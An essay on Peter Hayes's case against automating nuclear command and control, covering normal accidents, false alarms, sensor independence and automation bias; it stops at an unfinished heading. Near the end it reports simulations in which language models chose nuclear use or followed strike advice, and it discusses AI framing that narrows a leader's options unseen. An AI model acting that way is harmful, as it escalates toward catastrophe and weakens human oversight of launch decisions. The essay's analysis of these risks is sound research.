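# Peter Hayes's case against automating nuclear launch decisions

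## Who is Peter Hayes, and what has Hayes said about AI in nuclear command?

Peter Hayes is co-founder and executive director of the Nautilus Institute for Security and Sustainability, a non-governmental research and advocacy group, and has written for years about how a nuclear war could start by mistake. Hayes was born in Melbourne in 1953 and wrote a doctoral thesis at Berkeley on non-proliferation in Northeast Asia. His books cover American nuclear forces in the Pacific (*American Lake*, with Lyuba Zarsky and Walden Bello) and in Korea (*Pacific Powderkeg*). His later work is mostly about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures, sensors and links through which leaders learn of attacks and direct nuclear forces. In the first three months of 2018, Hayes published papers on what terrorists, social media storms and quantum technology could do to these systems,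 and another on a 1976 crisis in Korea that he considers a near miss. Peter L. Hays, who wrote *On the Precipice* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and nuclear command, is a different person.

Hayes has said very little about AI directly. His work supports a case for restraint in automating nuclear command, mostly through an argument about how complex systems fail. That argument concerns computers, sensors and military organizations in general, and he largely leaves readers to extend it to AI.

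### From the sensor to the launch crew

A warning in NC3 can begin when a satellite picks up the heat of a rocket motor. Ground radars should pick up the missile some minutes later, once it has climbed above their horizon. Officers at a warning centre compare the readings and consider whether the signal could be a test, a space launch or a software fault. These satellites, radars and officers make up early warning. If the officers cannot rule out an attack, they bring in the national leader, who hears their assessment and prepared options for responding. Decision support is software that helps at this stage by sorting the information, assessing the threat or suggesting options. If the leader decides to strike, the order goes out as a short coded message, and the launch crews check that it is authentic before they fire.

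An intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and detecting it, assessing it and sending an order all use up part of that time. For a missile launched from a submarine, Hayes (2015), in *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era*, put the time between warning and detonation at 5 to 15 minutes.

The time limit matters most under launch on warning, a posture that allows a state to fire its missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. It appeals to states because missiles in silos are fixed targets, and a leader who waits for proof may lose them. But the leader must then act only on sensor data and analysts' reports, and nobody can call a ballistic missile back.

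AI could enter this chain at three places. In early warning, it could classify sensor data and estimate the likelihood that an attack is under way. In decision support, it could predict an adversary's next move and rank the possible responses. In the launch stage, it could issue or carry out the order without a person deciding.

Governments have found it easiest to agree about launch decisions. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or executing a nuclear launch, and cites the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. That consensus does not cover early warning and decision support, where the plans for automation are concentrated. According to the Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, the automation the US Defense Department has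 been considering may leave people the final authority to launch, while machines do most of the work of assessing enemy moves and narrowing down the American responses.

### What Hayes wrote alone, 2015 and 2018

The 2015 essay is about East Asia, and Hayes takes sole responsibility for it. He mainly argues that nuclear war is now most likely to grow out of a local or regional conventional war, and that command systems are one way this could happen. The United States and China increasingly run conventional and nuclear forces over connected networks, so a fault or cyberattack in one can spread to the other. The NC3 systems of nine states also now affect one another, forming what Hayes calls a meta-system, and he thinks few leaders or scholars are paying attention to it.

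The body of the essay never mentions AI. Hayes does ask how well anyone understands such demanding systems in militaries "heavily reliant on automated and computerized control systems", and whether these systems create an "illusion of central control" over conventional and nuclear operations. He lists both among the questions that no one can yet answer, and he does not explain the illusion. He presumably means that a commander whose screens show every unit in its place would believe that the units, the software and the links between them will behave as the screens indicate.

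Two other passages come closer to the present debate. In one, Hayes worries that users far from the point of collection will misread sensor data that algorithms and people have already processed at several stages. In the other, he discusses the usual response to short warning times, which is to give leaders more accurate data almost instantly. He doubts that this helps much when they have only minutes, and thinks it may produce "false confidence and overly decisive decisions". He would rather slow the system down, though he concedes that this looks odd after decades of effort and billions of dollars spent on saving time. He did not address the possible reply that overload is a reason to use AI, since software that sorts the data faster leaves the leader longer to think.

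Three years later, on 9 April 2018, Hayes gave a lecture to a Middlebury seminar called "The President & the Bomb". The slides, *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2018), are subtitled "Is there a ghost in the machine?" The phrase comes from a philosophical dispute over whether the mind is separate from the body. Hayes claims that no one can separate the two in NC3. A commander's reasoning, fears and possible paranoia pass through the system and interact with faulty procedures, accidents and misread signals, so better hardware alone would not make nuclear command safe.

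AI appears once in the slides, in Hayes's list of seven current stresses on NC3: Russia, China, ballistic missile submarines, North Korea, false alarms (including those that social media could trigger), attacks by non-state groups, and "Disruptive AI, Q-Tech", where Q-Tech means quantum technology. The first six get at least a slide each. The seventh gets a slide on quantum technology alone, covering communications, encryption, very large computations, the monitoring of arms agreements, and sensing that could expose hidden weapons and command posts. The code of conduct that Hayes sketches near the end would require two people for every launch decision but has no rule about AI. Hayes may have said more about AI in the room.

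The question about the illusion of central control returns at the end, in almost the same words as in 2015. This repetition is probably better evidence of what worried Hayes than the single mention of AI. He worried about commanders who trust automated systems too much, whether or not those systems use AI.

### What Hayes signed with others, 2019

*Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (2019) contains much more about AI, but nearly all of it is a record of what other people said. Hayes wrote it with Binoy Kampmark, Philip Reiner and Deborah Gordon to report on a two-day workshop of about fifty experts at Stanford's Hoover Institution in January 2019. Under the Chatham House Rule, they could report remarks but not name the speakers. Their main claim is that NC3 needs to be studied across all nuclear-armed states together, because the systems are growing more complex, have no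 common performance standards, and could interact in a crisis in ways that nobody understands well.

Participants did not agree about AI. In the summary, Hayes and colleagues describe AI, hypersonic weapons, quantum computing and cyber capabilities as "simultaneously promising and problematic". Better data processing and early warning might make deterrence more stable, but the same technologies might also produce false reports of strikes or let an attacker deceive the software that interprets data and supports decisions.

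Much of the discussion was about China. Participants thought China might adopt AI and quantum technology early, without clearly understanding their weaknesses, and saw evidence that it was already using them to combine intelligence and improve remote sensing. They could not tell whether Chinese military thinking had embraced full automation, or an equivalent of Russia's Dead Hand, a semi-automatic system for ordering retaliation if an attack has killed the leadership. The workshop did not discuss automated launch more directly than this.

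Participants also warned that machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following written rules, was mostly untested "in the wild" and unpredictable outside test conditions. The claim that it is mostly untested has become outdated since January 2019, but its unpredictability is still a serious objection. Participants expected AI to need some human involvement for the foreseeable future and, Hayes and colleagues report, repeatedly cautioned against hype about its value.

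The most concrete passage describes automation that Russia already has, without using the word "AI". Algorithms interpret data from Russia's early warning sensors, and the person monitoring them rarely needs to step in. Participants noted that the system could still go wrong because of staff error or natural phenomena that the algorithms do not yet cover.

Hayes's own words are in an appendix, which reproduces his opening speech of 22 January 2019. Only one sentence of the speech deals with AI. Hayes told the workshop that the American system, a combination of more than 107 separate systems, was about to undergo "a total remake" with AI, quantum and cyber technologies. He said each of these was "only beginning to be understood" and that they could arguably fundamentally change the current understanding of NC3 and its effects. He added that many of the resulting problems would matter as much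 or more to other nuclear states, which might be able to avoid repeating bad practice.

This is the most direct statement on AI by Hayes alone in these four documents. He makes the modest claim that people do not yet understand what they are about to install. He does not claim that AI will make NC3 less safe, and he does not distinguish between warning, advice and launch.

### What the Nautilus Institute published, 2020

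*Last Chance* (2020), which the Nautilus Institute wrote with the Stanley Center for Peace and Security and Technology for Global Security, does not have Hayes's name on its byline. Hayes directs one of the three organizations and took part in a podcast about the proposal, so some involvement is a fair guess. But the paper carries Nautilus's usual notice that its views are not necessarily those of the institute, and quoting it as Hayes's own words would be a mistake.

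It mainly argues that leaders need a very simple and secure hotline, which the three organizations call CATALINK, because existing systems may fail in a crisis. The Nautilus Institute and its partners cite AI as part of the reason, grouping it with cyberwarfare and autonomous vehicles as technologies that could greatly speed up escalation and add uncertainty when commanders have to decide.

The detail comes from presentations at a workshop in October 2019, one of which, by Alexa Wehsener, had the title "NC3 Meets Deep Learning". By this account American NC3 comprises more than 200 systems, of which 102 are publicly known, and about 39 percent could be candidates for AI. The Nautilus Institute and its partners do not explain how anyone arrived at that figure, or whether it refers to all the systems or only to the known ones, so it is best treated as a rough guess. The possible uses include:

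- choosing targets in real time from data on weather, traffic and casualties;
- recovering messages from transmissions that are hard to read;
- recognizing images and voices, and detecting anomalies.

The main worry was deep neural networks, the many-layered programs behind most recent AI. These can produce false positives, which in early warning are reports of an attack that is not happening. They also need a lot of training data and constant testing and retraining. The organizers expected commanders under time pressure to turn to AI more and more, and concluded that leaders would need a reliable way to check its output.

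AI also appears in three of the four crisis scenarios that the participants worked through. In one, automated response systems based on machine learning appear to have helped start a clash near Taiwan that sinks an American frigate and two Chinese submarines. In another, set in Korea, analytical tools exist but states cannot use them together, partly because the tools are opaque. In the third, titled "A Bad Model", a NATO aircraft accidentally fires missiles at Russian batteries in Kaliningrad, and an American early warning system that relies on AI then reports a rising probability of a Russian counterattack. Its engineers cannot explain the alerts, and there are signs that a past cyberattack corrupted the models' training data.

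The organizers wrote these scenarios to test the design of a hotline, so they show what informed people found plausible in 2019 and are not evidence of how such AI systems behave. AI is used in early warning and decision support in the Kaliningrad case and in conventional forces in the Taiwan case, but no machine launches a nuclear weapon in any of the scenarios.

### Since 2020

A general web search found nothing by Hayes on AI from after 2020. This is weak evidence that nothing exists, since the search could easily have missed a talk, podcast or short commentary. In the two works he wrote alone and the 2019 speech, all from 2020 or earlier, Hayes mentions AI only in one list item and one sentence, and twice asks a question about automated control. He does not plainly say in any of them that AI should stay out of nuclear launch decisions.

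## Why does Hayes expect complex nuclear systems to fail?

Hayes thinks a nuclear command system can fail disastrously even when its equipment works and its staff do their jobs. He argues that the system has too many interacting parts for anyone to foresee every way they might combine. Short warning times couple those parts tightly, so a fault can spread before anyone understands it. Rival states' systems also react to each other, so a war could start even if every national system did what its designers intended. Hayes took most of this argument from four American scholars, whom he credits. His own contribution is mainly to apply it to nine nuclear-armed states and to modern digital networks.

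### Accidents without a broken part

The first two premises come from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in nuclear power stations, chemical plants and other hazardous technologies. He thought the two most important properties of such systems were complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that there is little time or slack to stop a fault from spreading. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident, even if every part is well run. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

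Either property is easier to manage alone. A university is complex, but a problem in one department rarely harms the others before somebody fixes it.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested this theory against the history of American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, and much of Hayes's 2018 lecture summarizes the results. Several cases come from the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962, a bear climbed a fence at one base, which set off the wrong alarm at another, and crews there prepared nuclear-armed interceptors for take-off. Three days later, a radar station at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported what looked like a missile from Cuba. A software test was simulating a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite appeared on the screen. Other radars that could have corrected the mistake were not working, and nobody had told the operators to expect the satellite.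 They passed the warning to Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. A few minutes after the predicted impact in Florida, nobody had detected an explosion.

### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

Seventeen years later, a simulated attack again entered the warning system, this time at NORAD, which is responsible for the air defence of North America. According to the U.S. Space Force, staff at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado were to test new warning software by simulating a third world war on an off-line backup system, using hundreds of artificial launch messages.

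In Hayes's summary of Sagan, the simulated attack appeared on live screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the backup command post at Fort Ritchie as a full-scale Soviet attack from land and sea. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles at 1,400. NORAD alerted the whole air defence force, and ten interceptors took off. Officers then contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that none had detected an attack. NORAD cancelled the alarm after about six minutes by Hayes's account, or eight by the Archive's. The president's airborne command post also took off, but only after NORAD had declared the alarm false.

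Accounts of what caused the NORAD false alarm differ. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes it to a technician who loaded a training tape into a NORAD computer by mistake. Hayes reports that NORAD was testing software on a new computer that also fed the real displays, and that it was never able to reproduce the error. He adds that the interceptors took off because of separate errors in the format of messages. A fault caused by an interaction that NORAD could not reproduce would fit Perrow's theory much better than a wrongly loaded tape, which better training might have prevented.

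On either account, the agreement between the four command posts meant little, because all of them were showing the same false data. Officers stopped the alarm because they could check the sensors by a separate route and had enough time to do so. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, they were also sceptical from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the same officers would have judged the same screens in October 1962.

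### A patchwork with a million lines of code

Hayes thinks the conditions behind the 1979 alarm still exist, because engineers keep adding new software, sensors and links to old equipment. As evidence, he cites a 2010 contract notice from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's communications. The notice described American NC3 as a "patchwork of disparate systems" with no single operating system or coding language.

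This shows that the system is complicated, but not that it is tightly coupled. A patchwork can even be safer in one respect, since a fault in one operating system may not affect equipment that runs on another. In 2014, Strategic Command described a plan to replace hard-wired links between fixed points with a network that uses internet protocols. On Hayes's own theory, that plan seems more worrying than the patchwork. It could make NC3 more uniform and easier to run, but it could also give faults more ways to spread.

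Hayes's most detailed example is FAB-T, a family of terminals through which the president and senior commanders are supposed to reach nuclear forces by satellite. Its software had about 1.3 million lines of code, written over eight years. In September 2011, more than a hundred reports of software anomalies were still open, and engineers were closing them about as fast as they found new ones. Hayes and colleagues add that software problems later stopped some terminals from receiving emergency orders and corrupted the content of other orders. After the contractor fixed the software, testers tried it again in June 2015 and found that most of the old problems were gone but some new ones had appeared. According to Hayes, a crucial link was still less reliable in 2016 than its users required.

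In *Nuclear Command-and-Control in the Quantum Era*, an essay published shortly before the lecture, Hayes (2018) suggested that code of this size may produce disabling errors faster than anyone can fix them. The FAB-T record does not quite support that, since engineers roughly kept pace. The record also ends a decade ago, and testing is supposed to find faults before equipment enters service. Most importantly, a terminal that loses messages makes it harder to carry out a leader's launch order, but does not by itself make a mistaken launch more likely. FAB-T is good evidence that complex NC3 software is hard to get right, but much weaker evidence that it could start a war.

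Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, goes further and describes NC3 software as too complex ever to be fully verified. Paul Davis, a RAND researcher and former senior Pentagon official, supports nuclear modernization and is not an obvious ally of Hayes, but he cites Hayes's quantum essay at this point, so his view is not independent support. Better methods of proving software correct could also weaken the claim. They would help less with Hayes's main concern, which he takes largely from the engineer Nancy Leveson, that two programs can each meet their specifications and still interact badly.

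### Why more sensors may not help

The usual defence against a false alarm is to check it against another sensor. Hayes draws on Ashton Carter, a physicist and later US defense secretary, who examined the problem in a 1987 book on nuclear operations. Carter thought it very unlikely that several sensors would wrongly report an attack at the same moment, unless they had a common failure mode. Extra sensors do not protect against a common failure mode, because a single cause makes them all fail together.

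Carter also wrote that in the warning system, "conflicting sensor data are not an aberration, but the norm". Adding sensors can produce more conflicts and requires more software to combine the results, and that software may itself become the common failure mode. Carter concluded that too much redundancy could make both launching on false data and missing a real attack more likely. He did not reject redundancy altogether, and he thought clearer information about an attack and fewer sensor outages would reduce both errors.

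This example, which uses invented numbers rather than Hayes's, shows how much independence matters. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way at any given check is 1 in 1,000,000. A sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 checks when there is no attack. Over 100 million checks, there would be about 100 real attacks, and the alarms would divide as follows:

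| Sensors reporting an attack | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two that fail independently | 98 | 1 | about 99% |
| Two that always fail together | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two that share 1 in 100 of their false alarms | 98 | 101 | about 49% |

A second sensor turns a very weak warning into a strong one if it is independent of the first, but adds nothing if the two always fail together. The last row, perhaps the most important in practice, shows that even a small overlap in the sensors' failures cuts the chance that an attack is real from 99 percent to about 50 percent.

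The result also depends heavily on what people believe before the alarm. If a crisis leads them to put the chance of attack at 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the same sensor should make them about 91 percent sure of an attack. This may be why calm relations helped so much in 1979. Participants at the 2019 Stanford workshop saw a calculator that works on the same principle and, Hayes and colleagues report, discussed how people tend to underestimate the probability of false positives.

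If one AI model interpreted the data from both an infrared satellite and a ground radar, the two instruments would still observe different things, and random noise in one would not appear in the other. But a gap in the model's training, a software update or a successful cyberattack could affect its reading of both. The model might also use the satellite's report to interpret an unclear radar signal, in which case the radar would no longer provide independent confirmation. An officer would see two confirmations but might have little more evidence than one would provide. Hayes does not extend Carter's argument in this way.

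AI could also improve warning. In the example, a model that cut one sensor's false alarms to a tenth would raise the chance that an alarm was real from about 1 percent to 9 percent. A second independent sensor would raise it much more. The safest use of AI would therefore be to interpret each sensor's data separately, with different models, training data and staff.

According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Chinese experts want to combine data from different kinds of sensor and are optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. The Foundation warns that this could undermine the practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects. It also judges that China probably prefers technical solutions to political safeguards that would slow its response, but is unlikely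 to maintain automated retaliation.

### How launch on warning removes the last check

The Moorestown alarm in 1962 proved false when the predicted time of impact passed and nothing exploded. No software fault could affect this check. A state can always use it if it is willing to wait for the first explosion, but not if it launches on warning.

Launch on warning also leaves less time for every earlier check. In 1979, NORAD needed six to eight minutes to check a false attack that included submarine-launched missiles. Hayes puts the flight time of such missiles at 5 to 15 minutes. At five minutes, the warheads would have landed before NORAD had finished checking, and the president would have had no time to decide. The fault would have been the same under any posture, but launch on warning makes an undiscovered fault far more dangerous.

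Davis describes two Cold War arguments for the posture: missiles in their silos were in danger, and an attack might paralyse the command system and greatly weaken any response that still got through. But Hayes reports that Carter concluded enough American forces and communications would survive for massive retaliation, even if it came late. Davis thinks the United States could reasonably wait many hours after a surprise attack before responding. These judgments depend partly on American missile submarines at sea, so a country with fewer or more exposed weapons would have less reason to reach the same conclusions.

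AI might save some time. Officers spent much of the 1979 alarm contacting the sensor stations, and software could compare the raw data in seconds. But it would have to get that data through a channel separate from the one that fed the displays, or it would confirm the same mistake faster.

In the quantum essay, Hayes speculates that new sensors could expose hidden missiles and command centres and shrink the time for a decision from minutes to seconds. AI "may substitute for humans whose brains are too slow". He calls the essay's forecasts "guesstimates", and this one depends on quantum sensors that may never work well enough. Still, it is the clearest link Hayes draws, when writing alone, between shorter warning times and replacing people with machines.

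### When two safe systems meet

The failures described so far could happen inside one country. National NC3 systems also form a meta-system, which adds a risk that no country can remove by improving its own equipment. Hayes compares this risk to a mid-air collision between two airliners, in which the components on both sides can work as designed and still defeat each other.

A nuclear case might begin with a false alarm in one country. Its commanders raise the alert level as a precaution and move bombers or submarines. The other country's sensors detect the movements, and its commanders raise their own alert. The first country then detects that response, which seems to confirm the original warning. Nobody has broken a rule, and every sensor reading after the first error has been accurate. But the two countries' readings are no longer independent, and each side now has more reason to believe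 the next alarm.

The idea predates the term. In 1987, Carter asked how the lessons of complex systems would apply to American and Soviet forces taken as "one gigantic interacting system", but Hayes notes that he did not pursue the question. Sagan observed that Moscow may have known more about the actions of British bombers during the Cuban crisis than civilian officials in Washington did. The idea probably draws most on the work of Paul Bracken, a Yale professor of management and political science who was already describing nuclear command as both a cause and an effect of the risk of war in his 1982 dissertation. In *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, Bracken (2020) analysed national command systems and their linked behaviour as one global system.

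Hayes argues that this system has become harder to understand since the Cold War. He counted seven pairs of states or blocs that threatened each other with nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War, and sixteen in 2015. He also lists five kinds of trigger event that could have led a state to launch:

- badly designed procedures, or organizations that follow them poorly in a crisis;
- flawed information and poor decisions;
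- technical failures in weapons or command systems;
- an accidental nuclear explosion;
- loss of control over a warhead, or its acquisition by a non-state group.

States recognized and managed each of these separately during the Cold War, though Hayes thinks luck mattered more than management in some near misses. He worries most about several occurring together during a crisis. He also claims that a better national system could increase the overall risk if it passes errors on more efficiently. He argues that the loose connections between American regional commands in the Cold War damped errors that a centralized Soviet system would have spread.

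This is the least tested part of the argument. Sagan lacked the access to study the Soviet side, and Hayes lists how to measure complexity and coupling, within and between NC3 systems, among the open questions. For example, he describes North Korea's system as simple but very tightly coupled to its forces, so it is not obvious whether adding it makes the meta-system more or less prone to normal accidents. Without a way to measure these properties, analysts can use the theory to identify plausible dangers but not to rank them.

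### The high-reliability reply

The main rival to normal accident theory holds that some organizations run hazardous technology for decades with almost no serious accidents. Researchers such as Todd La Porte have studied how they do it, and the usual explanation is that leaders put safety first, train people constantly, provide backups and learn from mistakes. In the lecture, Hayes fairly presents this view's case that American NC3 was the best in the world, that its leaders were committed to safety, that the system was loose enough for people to recover from near misses, and that the world survived the Cold War.

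The false alarms of 1980 give this reply some support. On 3 June, NORAD's computers again showed signs of an attack, and officers held a conference to assess the threat. On 6 June, nearly identical data appeared. According to a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), staff contained this second alarm at a lower level, although some Strategic Air Command crews had already started their engines. The defense secretary, Harold Brown, told President Jimmy Carter to expect more false alerts but thought "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). After the 1979 alarm, however, State Department adviser Marshall Shulman had said that such events were not rare and that the complacency about them was disturbing.

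Backups provided by people can fail together too. In August 2007, airmen loaded six cruise missiles with live warheads onto a bomber in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana. Hayes lists six successive mistakes, several by people assigned to check what the missiles carried, and the warheads went without their required protection for 36 hours. The episode counts against the assumption that six checks are six times as good as one, though it is not a normal accident in Perrow's full sense because it involved no false warning and little time pressure.

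The absence of an accidental nuclear war so far does not show that the risk is tolerably low. If the risk had been 10 percent a year since 1960, the chance of reaching 2026 without such a war would have been about 1 in 1,000, so a risk that high is very hard to believe. But at 1 percent a year, which would still be intolerable, the chance would have been about one in two. The record is therefore consistent with a risk of 1 percent a year as well as with a far smaller one.

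Near misses do not settle the debate either, because both sides can cite them as evidence. In the 1979 case, normal accident theorists can point to the fault that nobody foresaw, and reliability theorists to the officers who caught it within minutes. Normal accident theory is also hard to refute, since its supporters can always say that the accident has not happened yet. Hayes comes close to this argument when he writes that complex organizations may perform excellently for a long time and then fail catastrophically.

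The evidence seems to show that unforeseen faults keep appearing in nuclear warning systems, but not that one of them must eventually cause a war. The two theories disagree less about automation than one might expect. In the reliability theory, safety depends on experienced people, independent checks and time to recover. Hayes adds that reliable organizations often depend on tacit knowledge missing from their written procedures. A designer who automated only those procedures could remove some of what had kept the system safe.

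## Would people still be deciding if AI gave the warning and the advice?

Few people propose letting a machine order a nuclear launch, so people would still formally make the decision. But keeping a person in charge protects against a false alarm only if that person can recognise one, and a leader who has a few minutes to respond and sees only what software has selected may see no reason to refuse.

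### Three officers who hesitated

Near the end of the 2018 lecture, Hayes lists officers who declined to act on an alarm or an order and asks whether such refusals could be an antidote when NC3 fails. The evidence for the three best-known cases varies a lot.

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Soviet early warning command centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983, when the system indicated that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. He reported a malfunction. Depp and Scharre (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that he doubted the warning because the number of missiles was suspiciously low and the early warning radars had not picked them up. Hayes attributes the false alarm to a rare alignment of sunlight, high clouds and the satellites' orbits. The main facts are well established, but it goes too far to say that Petrov alone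 prevented a war, because his job was to report, not to launch, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too.

Vasili Arkhipov was aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962, while American forces hunted it during the Cuban missile crisis. Hayes writes that Arkhipov was the political officer, commanded the flotilla, and cast one of three votes, opposing the firing of a nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. Later histories usually identify him as chief of staff of the submarine brigade and Ivan Maslennikov as the political officer. The vote is also doubtful, because Vadim Orlov, who served on board, did not describe a formal one. He recalled that the captain angrily ordered the torpedo made ready, then consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov and decided to surface.

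The third case may not have happened. Hayes states as fact that half an hour after midnight on 28 October 1962, Captain William Bassett's unit on Okinawa received an authenticated order to fire Mace nuclear missiles at China and Russia. Bassett challenged the order because American forces had not reached the highest state of alert, and he held back the missiles until an order to stand down arrived. The story comes mainly from John Bordne, an airman in the unit. Tovish (2015) published Bordne's account in *The Okinawa Missiles of October* with the caveat "if borne out as true". In that account, crews received orders to launch 32 missiles. According to a passage of the article reproduced in Behind the Black's *The Okinawa missiles of October*, Bordne had heard only one side of a phone call.

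*U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*, a Kyodo News report, cites testimony from more than one veteran. But Travis Tritten, a reporter for the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, wrote in a message published by the veterans' group TAC Missileers (2015) that four missileers had told him the close call could not have happened. Because these accounts conflict, the case is weak evidence.

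Only Petrov doubted a machine. Bassett, if the story is true, doubted an order from other people, and Arkhipov helped to calm a captain. Petrov's case supports keeping human judgment in early warning, but his judgment depended on having an idea of what a real attack would look like and radars that worked separately from the satellites. If software had merged the satellite and radar data into a single probability of attack, he might have seen neither of his reasons for doubt.

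People are also a source of danger in these stories. In Bordne's account, a lieutenant at another launch site told his crew to go ahead. On B-59, the captain was the first to want the torpedo ready.

### The ghost in the machine

Hayes does not assume human judgment is good. His "ghost in the machine" brings a commander's "secret fears, neuroses, psychosis, paranoia" into NC3 along with rationality. He ends the lecture by asking what to do with the ghosts if the world gets rid of the machines but keeps the people.

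He was apparently thinking of disarmament. Automation would instead keep the machines and remove some of the people. Hayes does not discuss whether that would get rid of the ghosts, but his argument suggests it would not. People would still choose the training data, set the alarm threshold and decide which movements count as preparation for an attack. A frightened military could build its fears into the software, where a later duty officer would find them harder to notice than a captain's rage.

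Slovic and Lin (2026) make a related argument about current systems in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They think AI could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information.

### How a leader could lose the choice

AI can narrow a decision long before anyone makes it. Shanahan, a retired general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries about systems that nobody considers part of nuclear command, control and communications. An analyst might use a language model to summarize reports on troop movements, and that summary might then enter a nuclear briefing without being labeled as AI-generated, so the leader would not know to question it. Shanahan thinks AI could create false confidence, and that in a crisis there may be no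 time to ask how it had shaped the intelligence. He would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

The wording of a report can also influence how people respond. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm that detects signs of a missile being fuelled. An analyst who reads "fueling" may look for more information, but "preparing to launch" already contains a conclusion. Similarly, software that ranks possible responses could steer a leader by leaving out the option to wait.

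American policy does not settle how much of this is acceptable. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Depp and Scharre ask whether a person could satisfy that rule by merely carrying an algorithm's recommendation to the president, or would have to understand the data and form a separate judgment.

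Russia's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, shows that having a person involved in a launch decision can guarantee little. As Depp and Scharre describe it, sensors look for signs of a nuclear attack, and the system then waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none arrives, it passes launch authority to a fairly junior officer on duty. That officer could in principle refuse, but would probably have only the system's report that the country was under nuclear attack and its leaders were silent, with no other way to check. Perimeter does have an advantage, since leaders who trust it have less reason to launch in a hurry.

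Long periods of routine also weaken human checks. Depp and Scharre think it unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine for hours and then suddenly spot its mistake and take over. They cite the US Army's Patriot air defence systems, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 with people in the loop both times.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An undergraduate thesis tested it by putting 113 people in a position like Petrov's. They read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early warning indicators. For each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI system. After each of the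 first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look very alarming, but the supposed AI put the chance of an attack at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Share that launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI with no obvious mistake in earlier crises | 31.4% |
| AI with one obvious mistake in an earlier crisis | 9.1% |

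Seeing one bad mistake seems to have been enough to make people think for themselves again. Officers might therefore be trained cheaply by practising with a system that sometimes fails badly. The rare failures of a more reliable system could also be more dangerous, because its users would have had less practice in doubting it.

The study had 113 people in three groups, and its percentages represent only 3, 11 and 4 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. About two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise, and only one crisis tested the bias. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so participants may have trusted any confident adviser, human or not. Two experiments outside the nuclear field, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), were better designed to test this because they gave people recommendations in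 matching words and varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A nuclear version would show whether people respond differently because the advice comes from a machine.

Professionals may also do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and three other studies that used experts this way found much weaker bias. Many of the remaining studies used online workers with little reason to try hard. This is good evidence against assuming that a missile warning officer would behave like the thesis participants. But warning officers never see a real nuclear attack, so they cannot learn from experience how their system would report one, and the national leader, who makes the decision,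 is usually not an expert.

The thesis also ran the test on two language models, ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the apparently reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason not to use one AI to check another if the second can see the first one's answer, because the two could then fail together.

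*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study from King's College London, had frontier models make the decisions themselves in simulated nuclear crises. P. W. Singer, who writes on technology and war, reports in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger" 95 percent of the time. Such a figure depends heavily on how often a simulation offers the nuclear option, what other options it includes, and whether a single warning shot counts the same as an all-out attack. Models may also treat an invented crisis differently from a real one.

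More importantly for human control, the 95 percent figure measures what models chose, not how often a president would follow their advice. The simulations are some evidence that an AI adviser could lean towards nuclear use. The thesis also supports this, since GPT-3.5 launched significantly more often than people did across all five crises, though the difference for GPT-4 was borderline.

### The Chinese ship

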